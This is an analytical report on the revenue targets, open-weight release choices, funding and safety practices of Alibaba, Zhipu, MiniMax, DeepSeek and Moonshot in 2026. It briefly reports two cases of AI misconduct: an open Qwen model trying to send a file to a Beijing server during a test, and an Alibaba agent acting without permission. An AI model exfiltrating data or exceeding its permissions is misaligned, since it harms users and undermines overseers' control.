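Although Alibaba has other businesses, it gave investors a revenue target for AI in May 2026. According to Yicai Global, managers expected annualised recurring revenue from AI models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. This measure is narrower than the AI product revenue in Alibaba's cloud results, which includes renting out computing power and was already running at 35.8 billion yuan a year. To reach the year-end target, models and applications would have to bring in 2.5 billion yuan in December.

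Alibaba then made its spending on models easier to see. The company says that from the June quarter it reported its AI laboratories, the consumer Qwen business and the QwenWork office product as one division instead of including them in "All Others". The division lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter and 10.5 billion in the September quarter, when its revenue rose 51% from a year earlier to 4.4 billion yuan. That quarter it lost about 2.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue, much like Zhipu and MiniMax in the first half.

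饶 attributes the larger loss partly to the cost of running the Qwen app. Each question uses computing power, so a free app costs more to run as it gains users. Revenue of 4.4 billion yuan a quarter is about 17.7 billion a year, but this probably excludes models that Alibaba sells through its cloud division. The published accounts therefore don't show whether Alibaba will meet its target.

In November, Wu Yongming also kept the longer-term target of more than US$100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030 and a profit margin of 20%. The cloud division's adjusted margin was 14.5% in the September quarter. Alibaba's managers set these targets, which no exchange requires, to justify a large AI budget. Analysts can now ask about them every quarter.

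### Qwen4-Max and the closed flagship models

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its new flagship, six weeks before the deadline for the 30-billion-yuan target, and did not publish the weights. It opened a limited preview on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), and made the model generally available on 16 November. 饶 dates the launch to September, but Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) confirm that it was in November. The launch therefore fell in the December quarter and cannot have affected the September quarter's results.

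Most models in the Max series were closed, although Stan's article contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier flagships whose weights were open. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and of Qwen3-Max that September. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that top-tier Qwen models had been closed since late 2025, which is more accurate than crypto.news's description of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, released in April 2026, as a change of direction from open models to a paid flagship. Alibaba was therefore selling closed flagships well before it announced its AI revenue targets.

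The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, launched on 3 August 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to publish the weights the following week, its first open release of a model that large. The version it published lacked image input and the ability to read a million tokens at once, both of which the paid version had. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the licence:

- Products with more than 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.
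- Companies that host the model for others, or sell coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes US$50 million a year.

Under these terms, small developers can use the model freely, but large hosting companies need permission to use it to compete with Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu's MIT licence for GLM-5.2 has no such limit.

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 7% on the launch, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). Alibaba also published test results comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the promise of open weights was not the only reason to buy the shares. Twenty days later, the company agreed to sell HK$80 billion of new shares.

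Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are useful to compare because Alibaba launched them 15 weeks apart and both have 2.4 trillion parameters. Between the launches, Alibaba completed its share sale, reported the AI division's losses for the first time and came closer to its revenue deadline. This is the pattern one would expect if Alibaba opened the first model partly to impress investors before the share sale and closed the second to protect revenue.

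Alibaba may have had reasons other than revenue for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. One possible reason is concern about misuse, since a closed release gives the company more control over its strongest model. In October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, and Alibaba emphasised safety when it launched Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max might also have earned less publicity as an open model, since Alibaba's own charts showed it well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on one coding test. The US chip rule is an unlikely cause because it came out on the day of the launch, after the preview had begun.

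Alibaba is not known to have explained the decision. It said only that smaller Qwen4 models would follow with open weights, according to Bloomberg and TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. No good evidence links the closed weights to departures from the Qwen team, and Alibaba has been closing flagships since January 2025.

TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports a price cut, so Alibaba did not use its control of the model to charge more. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from US$4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to US$1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Low prices make sense for a company that wants many more customers by December, but one trying to increase its profit margin would have been more cautious.

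### When revenue outweighs publicity

Opening a model's weights pays for itself in direct sales if

k × s × p > 1

Here k is how many times larger total use of the model becomes, s is the developer's share of that use, and p is its new price as a fraction of the price it could have charged for a closed model. Suppose open weights triple the use of a little-known start-up's model, the start-up keeps half of that use, and competition lowers its price by 20%. Its revenue is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times what a closed model would have earned. A large cloud company already has customers, so publishing might increase use by only 20%. If the company keeps 80% of the total at the same lower price, its revenue is 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77 times what a closed model would have earned, a loss of almost a quarter.

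The formula leaves out the effect on the share price. A start-up that is about to sell shares might publish even if the result is below 1, because the publicity could be worth more than the lost sales. The formula also leaves out future benefits. Zhipu argues in its interim results that wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks, which helps it improve later models.

| Model | Weights | Which consideration seems to have won |
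|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's small and medium Qwen models | Open | Publicity, at little cost in sales |
| Most Qwen Max models, including Qwen4-Max | Closed | Revenue, possibly with safety |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open after about a week, with fewer features and a restrictive licence | A compromise |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 | Open after 4 to 14 days | Publicity, after a short period of exclusive sales |
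| MiniMax H3, a video model | Open | Publicity |

Companies lose little by giving away their cheapest models because they could charge little for them anyway. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* says that open models also bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, which can charge for computing regardless of the model's price. Flagship models sell for more, so Alibaba has more to lose by letting other companies host them.

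Zhipu has less to lose, because being known for the best open-weight model brings it customers it could not easily reach otherwise. MiniMax's Yan gave a similar reason in March, saying the company would stay open to attract outside developers, according to a Reuters report carried by WIXX. His decision to publish H3 is harder to explain by sales alone, because the Hailuo video service supplied a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. By the time H3 came out, though, the video sales it put at risk mattered less to MiniMax's growth.

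Delays, missing features and licence limits raise s, the developer's share of use, while keeping the publicity of an open release. Revenue pressure is therefore more likely to lead to these than to a completely closed model. Zhipu's delays grew after it listed, but it did publish GLM-5.3's weights, which the short-termism Stein describes would have given it strong reason to withhold. GLM-5.4 is a harder test of this prediction, because Zhipu launched it after its share price and gross margin had both fallen sharply. Zhipu has set no date for releasing the weights. If it never does, GLM-5.4 will be the first of its main models since the listing to stay closed.

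## Safety spending and restraint at listed firms

Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026, citing a safety evaluation. Neither its accounts nor MiniMax's include a figure for the cost of such evaluations, so researchers studying how listing affects safety have to rely on indirect evidence, such as staff numbers, outside grades and decisions to hold a model back.

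Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a company uses to test its models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they pose. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and escaping human control. Chinese developers also pay for censorship and data protection. Because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, a company can describe a large "safety" programme that has little to do with dangerous abilities.

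### What the companies disclose

Zhipu gave no separate figure for safety when it told investors how it would spend the money from its January listing. It allotted about 70% to research on general-purpose models, and about 10% each to its API platform, to partnerships and investments, and to working capital. The 70% may include safety testing, but Zhipu didn't disclose how much. Alibaba now reports the losses of its AI laboratories and applications, and Tencent reports those of its new AI products, but neither company lists safety work separately.

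The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI developers and publishes grades for their safety practices. Zhipu, which appears in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) under its newer name, Z.ai, reported a Safety Center with ten or more technical staff. They work on the safety of current products, for example by blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The survey also asked about longer-term safety research, and Zhipu listed no team for it.

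A team of ten would be about 1% of Zhipu's 937 employees at the end of 2025. If each person cost 2 million yuan a year, the team would cost 20 million yuan, or 0.6% of Zhipu's research and development costs. The true figure is probably higher, because ten is a minimum and testing also requires computing power. But even several times that amount would be too small to notice in Zhipu's accounts.

The table sorts some of the measures that Zhipu and MiniMax describe by the risk they mainly address.

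| Measure | Company | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| List of more than 500,000 sensitive terms | Zhipu | Banned content |
| Data-labelling rules based on "core socialist values" | Zhipu | Banned content |
| Automatic screening plus human review | MiniMax | Vulgar or infringing content |
| Encryption, access limits and phishing drills | Zhipu | Theft of data |
| Separate storage for Chinese and foreign users' data | MiniMax | Breaches of privacy law |
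| Ban on use in lethal autonomous weapons | Zhipu | Misuse by customers |
| Filters against use in cyberattacks | Zhipu | Dangerous misuse |
| Ability to restore an earlier model within 12 hours | Zhipu | Any serious fault in a model |

Chinese regulators require developers to control content and protect data, so a company would have reason to take most of these measures even if it had never considered whether its models had dangerous abilities. MiniMax's 2025 annual report also describes AI ethics reviews and checks on each product from approval to withdrawal. That passage covers improper content, flawed algorithms and data breaches, but gives no results from tests for dangerous abilities.

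Zhipu told the institute that within the past year it had tested its ability to restore an earlier model. It can do this only on computers it controls. It can't withdraw copies of GLM-5.2 that other people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### What Hong Kong's reporting code requires

Listing made Zhipu publish more about itself. Companies listed in Hong Kong must report each year under the exchange's Environmental, Social and Governance Reporting Code, and Zhipu prepared its first such report in March 2026.

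The code applies to companies of every kind. Its indicators cover energy, water, emissions, employment, suppliers, corruption, community work and product responsibility. Under product responsibility, a company reports customer complaints, quality checks, recalls for health and safety reasons, and how it protects intellectual property and customer data. None of the indicators concerns what an AI model can do. Zhipu marked the recall indicator as irrelevant to its main businesses.

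Some required figures are precise but uninformative. Zhipu reported that it used 20,035.5 tonnes of water and 1.12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That much electricity would run roughly a dozen large AI servers for a year, so the total must exclude nearly all the computing that Zhipu rents. The company also reported 32 attendances at data security training, but published no comparable figure for tests of dangerous abilities.

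Companies can go further than the indicators. Zhipu listed "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" among 22 topics it considered important. A board committee of three directors oversees environmental and social matters, along with business strategy and major fundraising. A separate ethics committee reviews models before development and before launch. Zhipu hasn't published how often the ethics committee has stopped or changed a model, which would be better evidence of its influence than its existence.

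The code may have had one useful side effect, because it requires companies to describe their whistleblowing procedures, though only under the heading of corruption. MiniMax accepts anonymous reports and lets staff go directly to the chairman of its audit committee if there is a conflict of interest. Its confidentiality agreements do not prevent staff from going to regulators. The policy covers "compliance, and other matters" as well as finance, so an engineer could probably use it to report worries about a model.

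Zhipu offers whistleblowers cash rewards and protection from retaliation, but as part of its anti-corruption programme. That may be why the Future of Life Institute still urged it to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. A written policy isn't enough by itself. The institute's reviewers cited documented retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower at Alibaba, which has been listed for far longer.

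### What a safety delay can cost

Stein's theory of short-termism suggests that managers would be quick to cut safety testing, since investors cannot see its benefits. But cutting a safety team costing 20 million yuan would have reduced Zhipu's adjusted loss in 2025 by only 0.6%. A delayed launch can cost shareholders far more than such a team.

If further safety tests had delayed GLM-5.2 until after the July share sale, Zhipu would have missed the rally that followed the launch and had to issue about 33 million new shares instead of 20 million. At the actual placement price, the extra stake for new investors would have been worth about HK$19 billion, several hundred times the assumed yearly cost of the safety team.

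This overstates the cost of a delay, because other news also lifted the shares and Zhipu could have postponed the sale. There is no evidence that it skipped tests to launch in June. But the calculation does show that shareholder pressure on safety would be strongest just before a share sale, when managers have a very good reason not to let ten engineers hold up a launch, even if they have little reason to dismiss them.

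Private developers face some of this pressure too. They lose customers and publicity when a model is late, and may be negotiating with investors at the time. But they can explain a delay to a few investors in confidence, while Zhipu, as a listed company, would have to explain it to the whole market or leave its shareholders to guess the reason.

### How listing could improve safety

Listed companies have duties that might encourage restraint, such as disclosing risks, but in practice prospectuses concentrate on risks to investors. MiniMax warned at the front of its prospectus that it was more likely to fail if it couldn't raise enough outside money. The main risks in Zhipu's prospectus were competition, dependence on other companies' computing resources and changing Chinese regulation. Harm that a model does to other people matters to investors mainly when it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost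 sales.

The duty to publish price-sensitive news has a similar weakness. If investors wouldn't react to a test showing that a model could help with cyberattacks, the company would have no duty to announce the result. Some investors might welcome it as proof of the model's capability.

Liability for false statements should make a listed company's safety claims more trustworthy, but it could also make them vaguer. If a company promised to withhold any model that exceeded a stated danger level and then released one, shareholders might sue, a risk the company can avoid by never stating a level.

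Independent directors could ask to see test results before a launch. At Zhipu, they hold three of the nine board seats. The skills Zhipu lists for its directors include AI research, investment and accounting, but not AI safety, so the independent directors would probably need outside advice to judge the results.

Large institutional investors have the strongest financial reason to want more safety testing. Someone who owns only Zhipu shares can lose no more than the value of those shares, however much damage a Zhipu model does. A pension fund may also own shares in banks and power companies that a cyberattack using the model would harm. But the fund would do all the work of pressing for safer models and get only a small part of the benefit, so it may leave the job to others.

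### Safety grades before and after listing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded developers in December 2025, weeks before Zhipu listed, and the institute graded them again in July 2026. Zhipu's grades before and after it listed can therefore be compared with those of Alibaba, whose listing status did not change, and DeepSeek, which stayed private.

| Grade | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
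|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2025 | D | D− | D |
| Overall, July 2026 | D− | D− | F |
| Governance and accountability, December to July | D to F | D+ to D− | D to F |
| Information sharing, December to July | C− to D | D+ to D | C− to D− |
| Risk assessment, July 2026 | F | F | F |
| Safety framework, July 2026 | D− | D− | F |

For the July edition, seven experts judged companies on 37 indicators, using evidence published or submitted by 3 June. All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment category, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. The institute found little or nothing to assess. None of the three had a safety framework, which is a published plan that states which abilities would be too dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Zhipu and Alibaba still scored D− for safety frameworks, partly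 because they have dedicated safety teams.

Zhipu's overall grade fell one step after it listed, while DeepSeek's fell two. The difference suggests that listing helped slightly, but the comparison is weak. The institute had already chosen which companies to grade when DeepSeek released V4, and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey. The institute also added two indicators and a panel member between editions.

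The category grades give less support to the idea that listing helps. Public accounts, outside directors and disclosure duties should have improved governance and information sharing most, but Zhipu's governance grade fell by the same amount as DeepSeek's, and all three companies' grades for information sharing fell. Stricter marking may explain some of this, since Anthropic's grade for information sharing also fell.

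The wider group of nine developers shows no clear link between listing and score. On the index's 0 to 4.3 scale, the four that were listed or belonged to a listed group (Google DeepMind, Meta, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud) averaged 1.27, compared with 1.28 for the other five. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were unlisted at the evidence cutoff, had the two highest scores, and DeepSeek and Mistral, also unlisted, had the two lowest. These companies differ so much in nationality, founders' views and local law that the averages could hide a real effect of ownership.

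The index also rewards disclosure, and its staff cannot check most of what companies tell them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to return the survey. Alibaba did not, but reviewers judged it more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission. Alibaba is listed and was still rated more open than DeepSeek, which is not listed. This suggests that fear of investors does not make listed companies hide bad news about their models.

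### The influence of the state

The institute concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations rather than leadership by the companies. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference, similarly reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal requirement and that regulators concentrate on information security and content. Those rules apply to DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as to Zhipu, so they could easily hide any effect of listing.

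Several people told Asia Society that US chip restrictions undermine safety by leaving labs with less computing power for tests. A shortage would affect listed and private companies alike, and raising money by selling shares would not necessarily solve it. The argument also suits anyone who wants the restrictions lifted. Chip supply can't explain the missing safety frameworks, because writing them takes almost no computing power.

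Chinese officials are taking more interest in AI models' dangerous abilities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks (severe dangers that the most capable models might create) to its benchmark. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the government research institute CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments. If companies published their results, investors could compare them.

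Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China and tests models itself, also found an uneven trend in the first quarter of 2026. Its *AI Safety in China* reported as its main finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Official priorities may explain this better than shareholder pressure does. A report by a state-affiliated think tank, summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

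The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Investors rewarded Zhipu and MiniMax most for coding in 2026. This pushes both companies to improve a skill that is useful to hackers, even if shareholders have no opinion about safety.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

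Zhipu missed that deadline 11 months before it listed, so public shareholders were not the cause. In the spring of 2026, after listing, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it still had no published framework. It had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained. Those are fair reasons to revise the plan often, but investors and outside researchers can't judge it unless it is published.

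In December 2024 several Chinese developers also signed voluntary safety commitments, much like those foreign companies had made, through a national industry alliance. The institute's reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing such commitments, but one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

The institute found that four foreign developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all retreated from promises in their published frameworks to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Only two of the four belonged to listed groups, which suggests that competition weakens such promises whether or not a company has public shareholders.

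### Models held back for safety

The clearest recent case of restraint by a Chinese developer is from Moonshot, an unlisted company. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the potential improvement.

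Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Removing the material from training suits an open-weight model because people who download one can often undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Teaching the model something it never learned takes more data, skill and money, though a determined group could still do it.

The missing material seems to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Kimi K3.1 still did far better than Qwen4-Max on a coding test, so it could still compete for programmers. Moonshot may also have had business reasons for caution. After the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, a Chinese developer with foreign customers would want to avoid giving governments a reason to ban its own models.

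Moonshot's decision is weak evidence that private ownership makes restraint easier. Moonshot also depends on outside investors, and DeepSeek, which is also private, has the worst safety grade of the three Chinese developers in the index. A listed company could have made the same choice, because it would have had to publish a lower score on only one test, and investors might barely have noticed that beside the large gain over the previous model.

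Zhipu's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the closest example of restraint at a listed company. The delay makes sense as a precaution, because Zhipu could filter requests and block users while the model ran only on its own servers, but would lose that control once it published the weights. The delay also gave Zhipu two weeks of exclusive sales, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a loss for safety. If Zhipu had published its evaluation and stated which result would have stopped the release, outsiders could have told whether it used the delay to test the model or only to sell access.

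Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and Zhipu withheld those of GLM-5.4, but neither company is known to have given safety as the reason. Among the main 2026 releases by Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, no company is known to have withheld a finished model from paying customers because the model had dangerous abilities.

### What investors ask about

The questions reported from the big groups' 2026 results calls were about money and competition. None of them concerned dangerous abilities.

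No shareholder proposal on AI safety has come to light at any of the five listed companies. Zhipu and MiniMax have asked their shareholders to vote on other matters. In June, Zhipu sought approval for its Shanghai share sale, a new English name and changes to its articles of association, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board*. In September, MiniMax asked for a new mandate to issue shares.

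One broker, KGI, did mention safety in a July note comparing Zhipu with Anthropic. *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026) discusses whether Zhipu is "China's Emerging Anthropic" and lists AI safety, reasoning and writing code among the things Anthropic is known for. If banks and other cautious customers paid more for a model with a good safety record, investors would have a reason to reward safety work. Zhipu already earns money from financial companies and government agencies, which have a lot to lose from an unsafe model.

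Shareholders who wanted more testing at MiniMax would need the support of Yan Junjie, who holds 69% of the votes, enough to pass or defeat any ordinary safety proposal by himself. Zhipu has one vote per share, so its state funds, technology groups and other large shareholders could press for published test results.

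## DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance as a comparison

DeepSeek took its first outside money only in June 2026. Until then it was the best available contrast with a listed developer, because it had no outside investors who could sell its shares or refuse it money. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since each raised billions of dollars and begun preparing to list, which makes the contrast harder to draw. Most of DeepSeek's outside investors have no votes, so they have even less say over safety, or anything else, than MiniMax's public shareholders.

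### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang Wenfeng founded, paid for all of DeepSeek's work with its own money until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The Information describes the money as Liang's personal wealth. Either way, Liang decided how much to spend.

DeepSeek could therefore do without revenue. The Information's figures imply that it earned only about 48 million yuan in 2025, the year R1 made it famous. Zhipu earned 15 times as much. DeepSeek gave its models away on launch day, and it had no investors to reassure during the almost five months between V3.2 and V4.

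The arrangement also limited DeepSeek's budget to what High-Flyer and Liang could spare. The Information reports that DeepSeek decided to raise outside money because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. If that is right, fear of a competitor led DeepSeek to give up its financial independence, much as it seems to have driven Tencent's spending.

DeepSeek also needed money to keep its staff. 智通财经, a Chinese financial news site, reported in September that ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors had hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers. DeepSeek then had about 300 employees and planned to hire 150 more. A company that has never sold shares to outsiders has no agreed share price, so its researchers cannot easily tell what their share awards are worth. A funding round gives the shares a price, and a listing lets staff sell them.

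### The June 2026 round

In April, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking US$300 million or more. By June it had raised over 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion), according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. About 20 billion yuan of that came from Liang. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) puts the company's value after the round at about 400 billion yuan, while 智通财经 puts it at more than 350 billion. At 400 billion, DeepSeek sold about 12.5% of the company in the round, and only about 7.5% went to investors other than Liang. DeepSeek has not published these amounts, which come from unnamed people who know the deal.

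The terms were unusually harsh for the investors. They invested through a limited partnership that Liang manages and that holds the DeepSeek shares. They have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years, until about mid-2031. MiniMax's early investors, by comparison, could sell six months after it listed.

DeepSeek's new investors could therefore influence Liang only when he wanted more money. He wanted more within weeks, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL, the largest outside backers in June, invested again.

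China's state-backed AI investment fund got better terms, investing directly in DeepSeek instead of through the partnership and keeping its voting rights. No reliable figure for its stake has come out. In May, before the deal closed, Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, named a different state fund, the chip investor known as the Big Fund, as the round's leader. Jiang later reported that Liang had led it.

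The state therefore appears to be the only outside investor in the June round with a vote. Liang can presumably outvote it on almost anything, but officials rarely need a shareholder vote to influence a Chinese AI company. The Next Web, for example, mentions travel curbs on DeepSeek's staff. The fund's stake still gives the state formal standing to ask about chips, open models or a listing. Tencent lacks that standing, although it invested far more than most.

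### What Liang is said to have told investors

Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would put fundamental research ahead of short-term profit, keep developing open models and pursue artificial general intelligence. None of this comes from a recording or document that DeepSeek has released, and some of it has better support than the rest.

The promises on research and open models have the best support. Fan and Li (2026) write in the Bloomberg article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that senior managers told potential investors about the research priority and that Liang pledged in at least one meeting to continue with open models. The Decoder reports the same promises but may have relied on the same reporting.

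Jiang reports a more sweeping version from an online meeting in May. According to one unnamed source, Liang said DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. The account is plausible but depends on one person's memory or notes.

The weakest evidence is a supposed transcript that spread online in July. In it, Liang discusses DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the US. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. Liang was annoyed by the posts, but that doesn't show the transcript is real, because a forgery could have annoyed him just as much as a leak.

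DeepSeek's conduct supports the promise about open models better than the one about profit. It published V4's weights in April, when it was already talking to investors. But it has since increased its revenue about tenfold, hired its first finance chief and begun preparing to list. Liang also had a practical reason to play down profit, since investors warned not to expect any have less cause to complain. Zhipu's Tang Jie made a similar promise at a listed company, so we can learn little from such promises about the effect of private ownership.

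### The second round and the Shanghai plan

DeepSeek opened another funding round in mid-July. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, cites a target of at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. About ten days later, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that they would not sign agreements as planned. According to Fan and Li, this was partly because online posts had frustrated Liang.

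The round had resumed by late August, and DeepSeek had raised about US$15 billion by 22 October. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reports that the company increased its target twice. The founder was under very little pressure from his investors, since he could suspend such a large deal partly out of irritation and then raise more than he had planned.

Company registration records confirm part of this. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* reports that 31 investors hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through a new partnership, registered on 17 November. As in June, the investors are limited partners, but it is unclear whether the five-year ban on selling also applies to them. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors.

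The size of the stake is much better documented than the amount paid for it, which the records do not confirm. Press reports put the amount at 105.5 billion yuan, which would value DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion. The register lists Tencent's contribution as 329 million yuan for 9.57% of the partnership, which implies a total of only 3.4 billion yuan. Registered contributions can be much smaller than what investors pay, so this does not disprove the reports.

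DeepSeek now plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing and chose Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture capital firm GL Ventures, as its first chief financial officer. A CITIC Securities entity contributed 7.7% of the second-round partnership's money, so the adviser's group will profit if the shares do well.

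DeepSeek aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December and apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a possible listing in early 2027. A listing that early looks optimistic, given that Zhipu finished its preparatory tutoring in July 2026 and showed no sign of trading in Shanghai five months later.

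DeepSeek is privately funded, but it now has dozens of outside investors, including competitors, state-owned companies and suppliers. It still has no daily share price, and its shareholders cannot easily sell their shares.

### Moonshot's funding and listing plans

Moonshot has depended on outside investors for much longer. Its shareholders include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture capital firms IDG Capital and HSG. Its reported valuation rose more than elevenfold in about nine months.

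| 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Best available source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | US$700 million | US$10 billion | Lazarus |
| May | More than US$2 billion | More than US$20 billion | China Money Network for the money, 华尔街见闻 for the valuation |
| July | More than US$3.5 billion | US$35 billion, including the new money | 金融界 |
| September | Round under way | US$50 billion, before the new money | 金融界 and 华尔街见闻 |

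Moonshot's investors in May included China Mobile and the delivery company Meituan, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). 金融界's *月之暗面秘密交表港交所启动IPO 投前估值500亿美元* (2026) reports that demand in July was more than three times the target and that Moonshot closed the round early. All these figures come from the press, and a particular one may be wrong, but investors' willingness to come back at higher prices makes the general trend believable.

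Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in late 2025 that he was in no hurry to list. By July 2026, the company had sent its shareholders a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing in as little as six months. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was preparing the listing before it released its Kimi K3 model that month. Moonshot filed a confidential application in early September, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost carried in 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Moonshot declined to comment. China Money Network puts the target for the share sale at US$3 billion.

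Yang changed his mind in the same months that Zhipu and MiniMax showed how much a listed developer could raise. He also had other reasons, including the cost of more computing power. K3 attracted so many users that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to save capacity for existing ones.

Chinese regulators complicated Moonshot's listing plan by issuing new rules, after which the company began an overhaul to unwind its overseas holding structure (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元* reported on 10 September that the overhaul was still unfinished, that Moonshot could list in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and that it was also considering Shanghai. DoNews labels the article as machine-written, so the dates need confirmation from another source.

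### ByteDance's undisclosed spending

ByteDance should be the best private counterpart to Alibaba and Tencent because it has a large, profitable business outside AI and can pay for chips without raising money from the public. But it does not publish accounts, so it has no audited capex figure to compare with Alibaba's 50.5 billion yuan or Tencent's 81.4 billion in the September quarter. Press estimates of its budget usually come from unnamed sources, and readers cannot check whether they include rented computing, overseas data centres or prepayments. These items can be large. Tencent's prepayments alone exceeded its reported capex in that quarter.

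In August, ByteDance was discussing a model with more than five trillion parameters, according to a LatePost headline that 华尔街见闻 also carried. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Training a five-trillion-parameter model would require a very large amount of computing, so ByteDance apparently did not need a stock market listing to consider spending heavily. This evidence is indirect, because discussing a model does not mean budgeting for it, and the cost of training depends on more than the number of parameters.

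An audited figure for ByteDance's spending would be most useful for the months around November's US chip rule. If ByteDance cut its spending plans by about as much as Alibaba did, chip supply would be the likely cause. If ByteDance kept spending while Alibaba cut back, pressure from Alibaba's shareholders would become a more plausible explanation.

### Raising money without a listing

The private start-ups raised more capital in 2026 than the listed ones, even though access to capital is supposed to be one of the main benefits of listing.

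| Company | Raised in 2026, to early December |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about US$23 billion, including about US$3 billion from Liang |
| Moonshot | at least US$6.2 billion |
| Zhipu | about US$4.7 billion |
| MiniMax | about US$2.7 billion |

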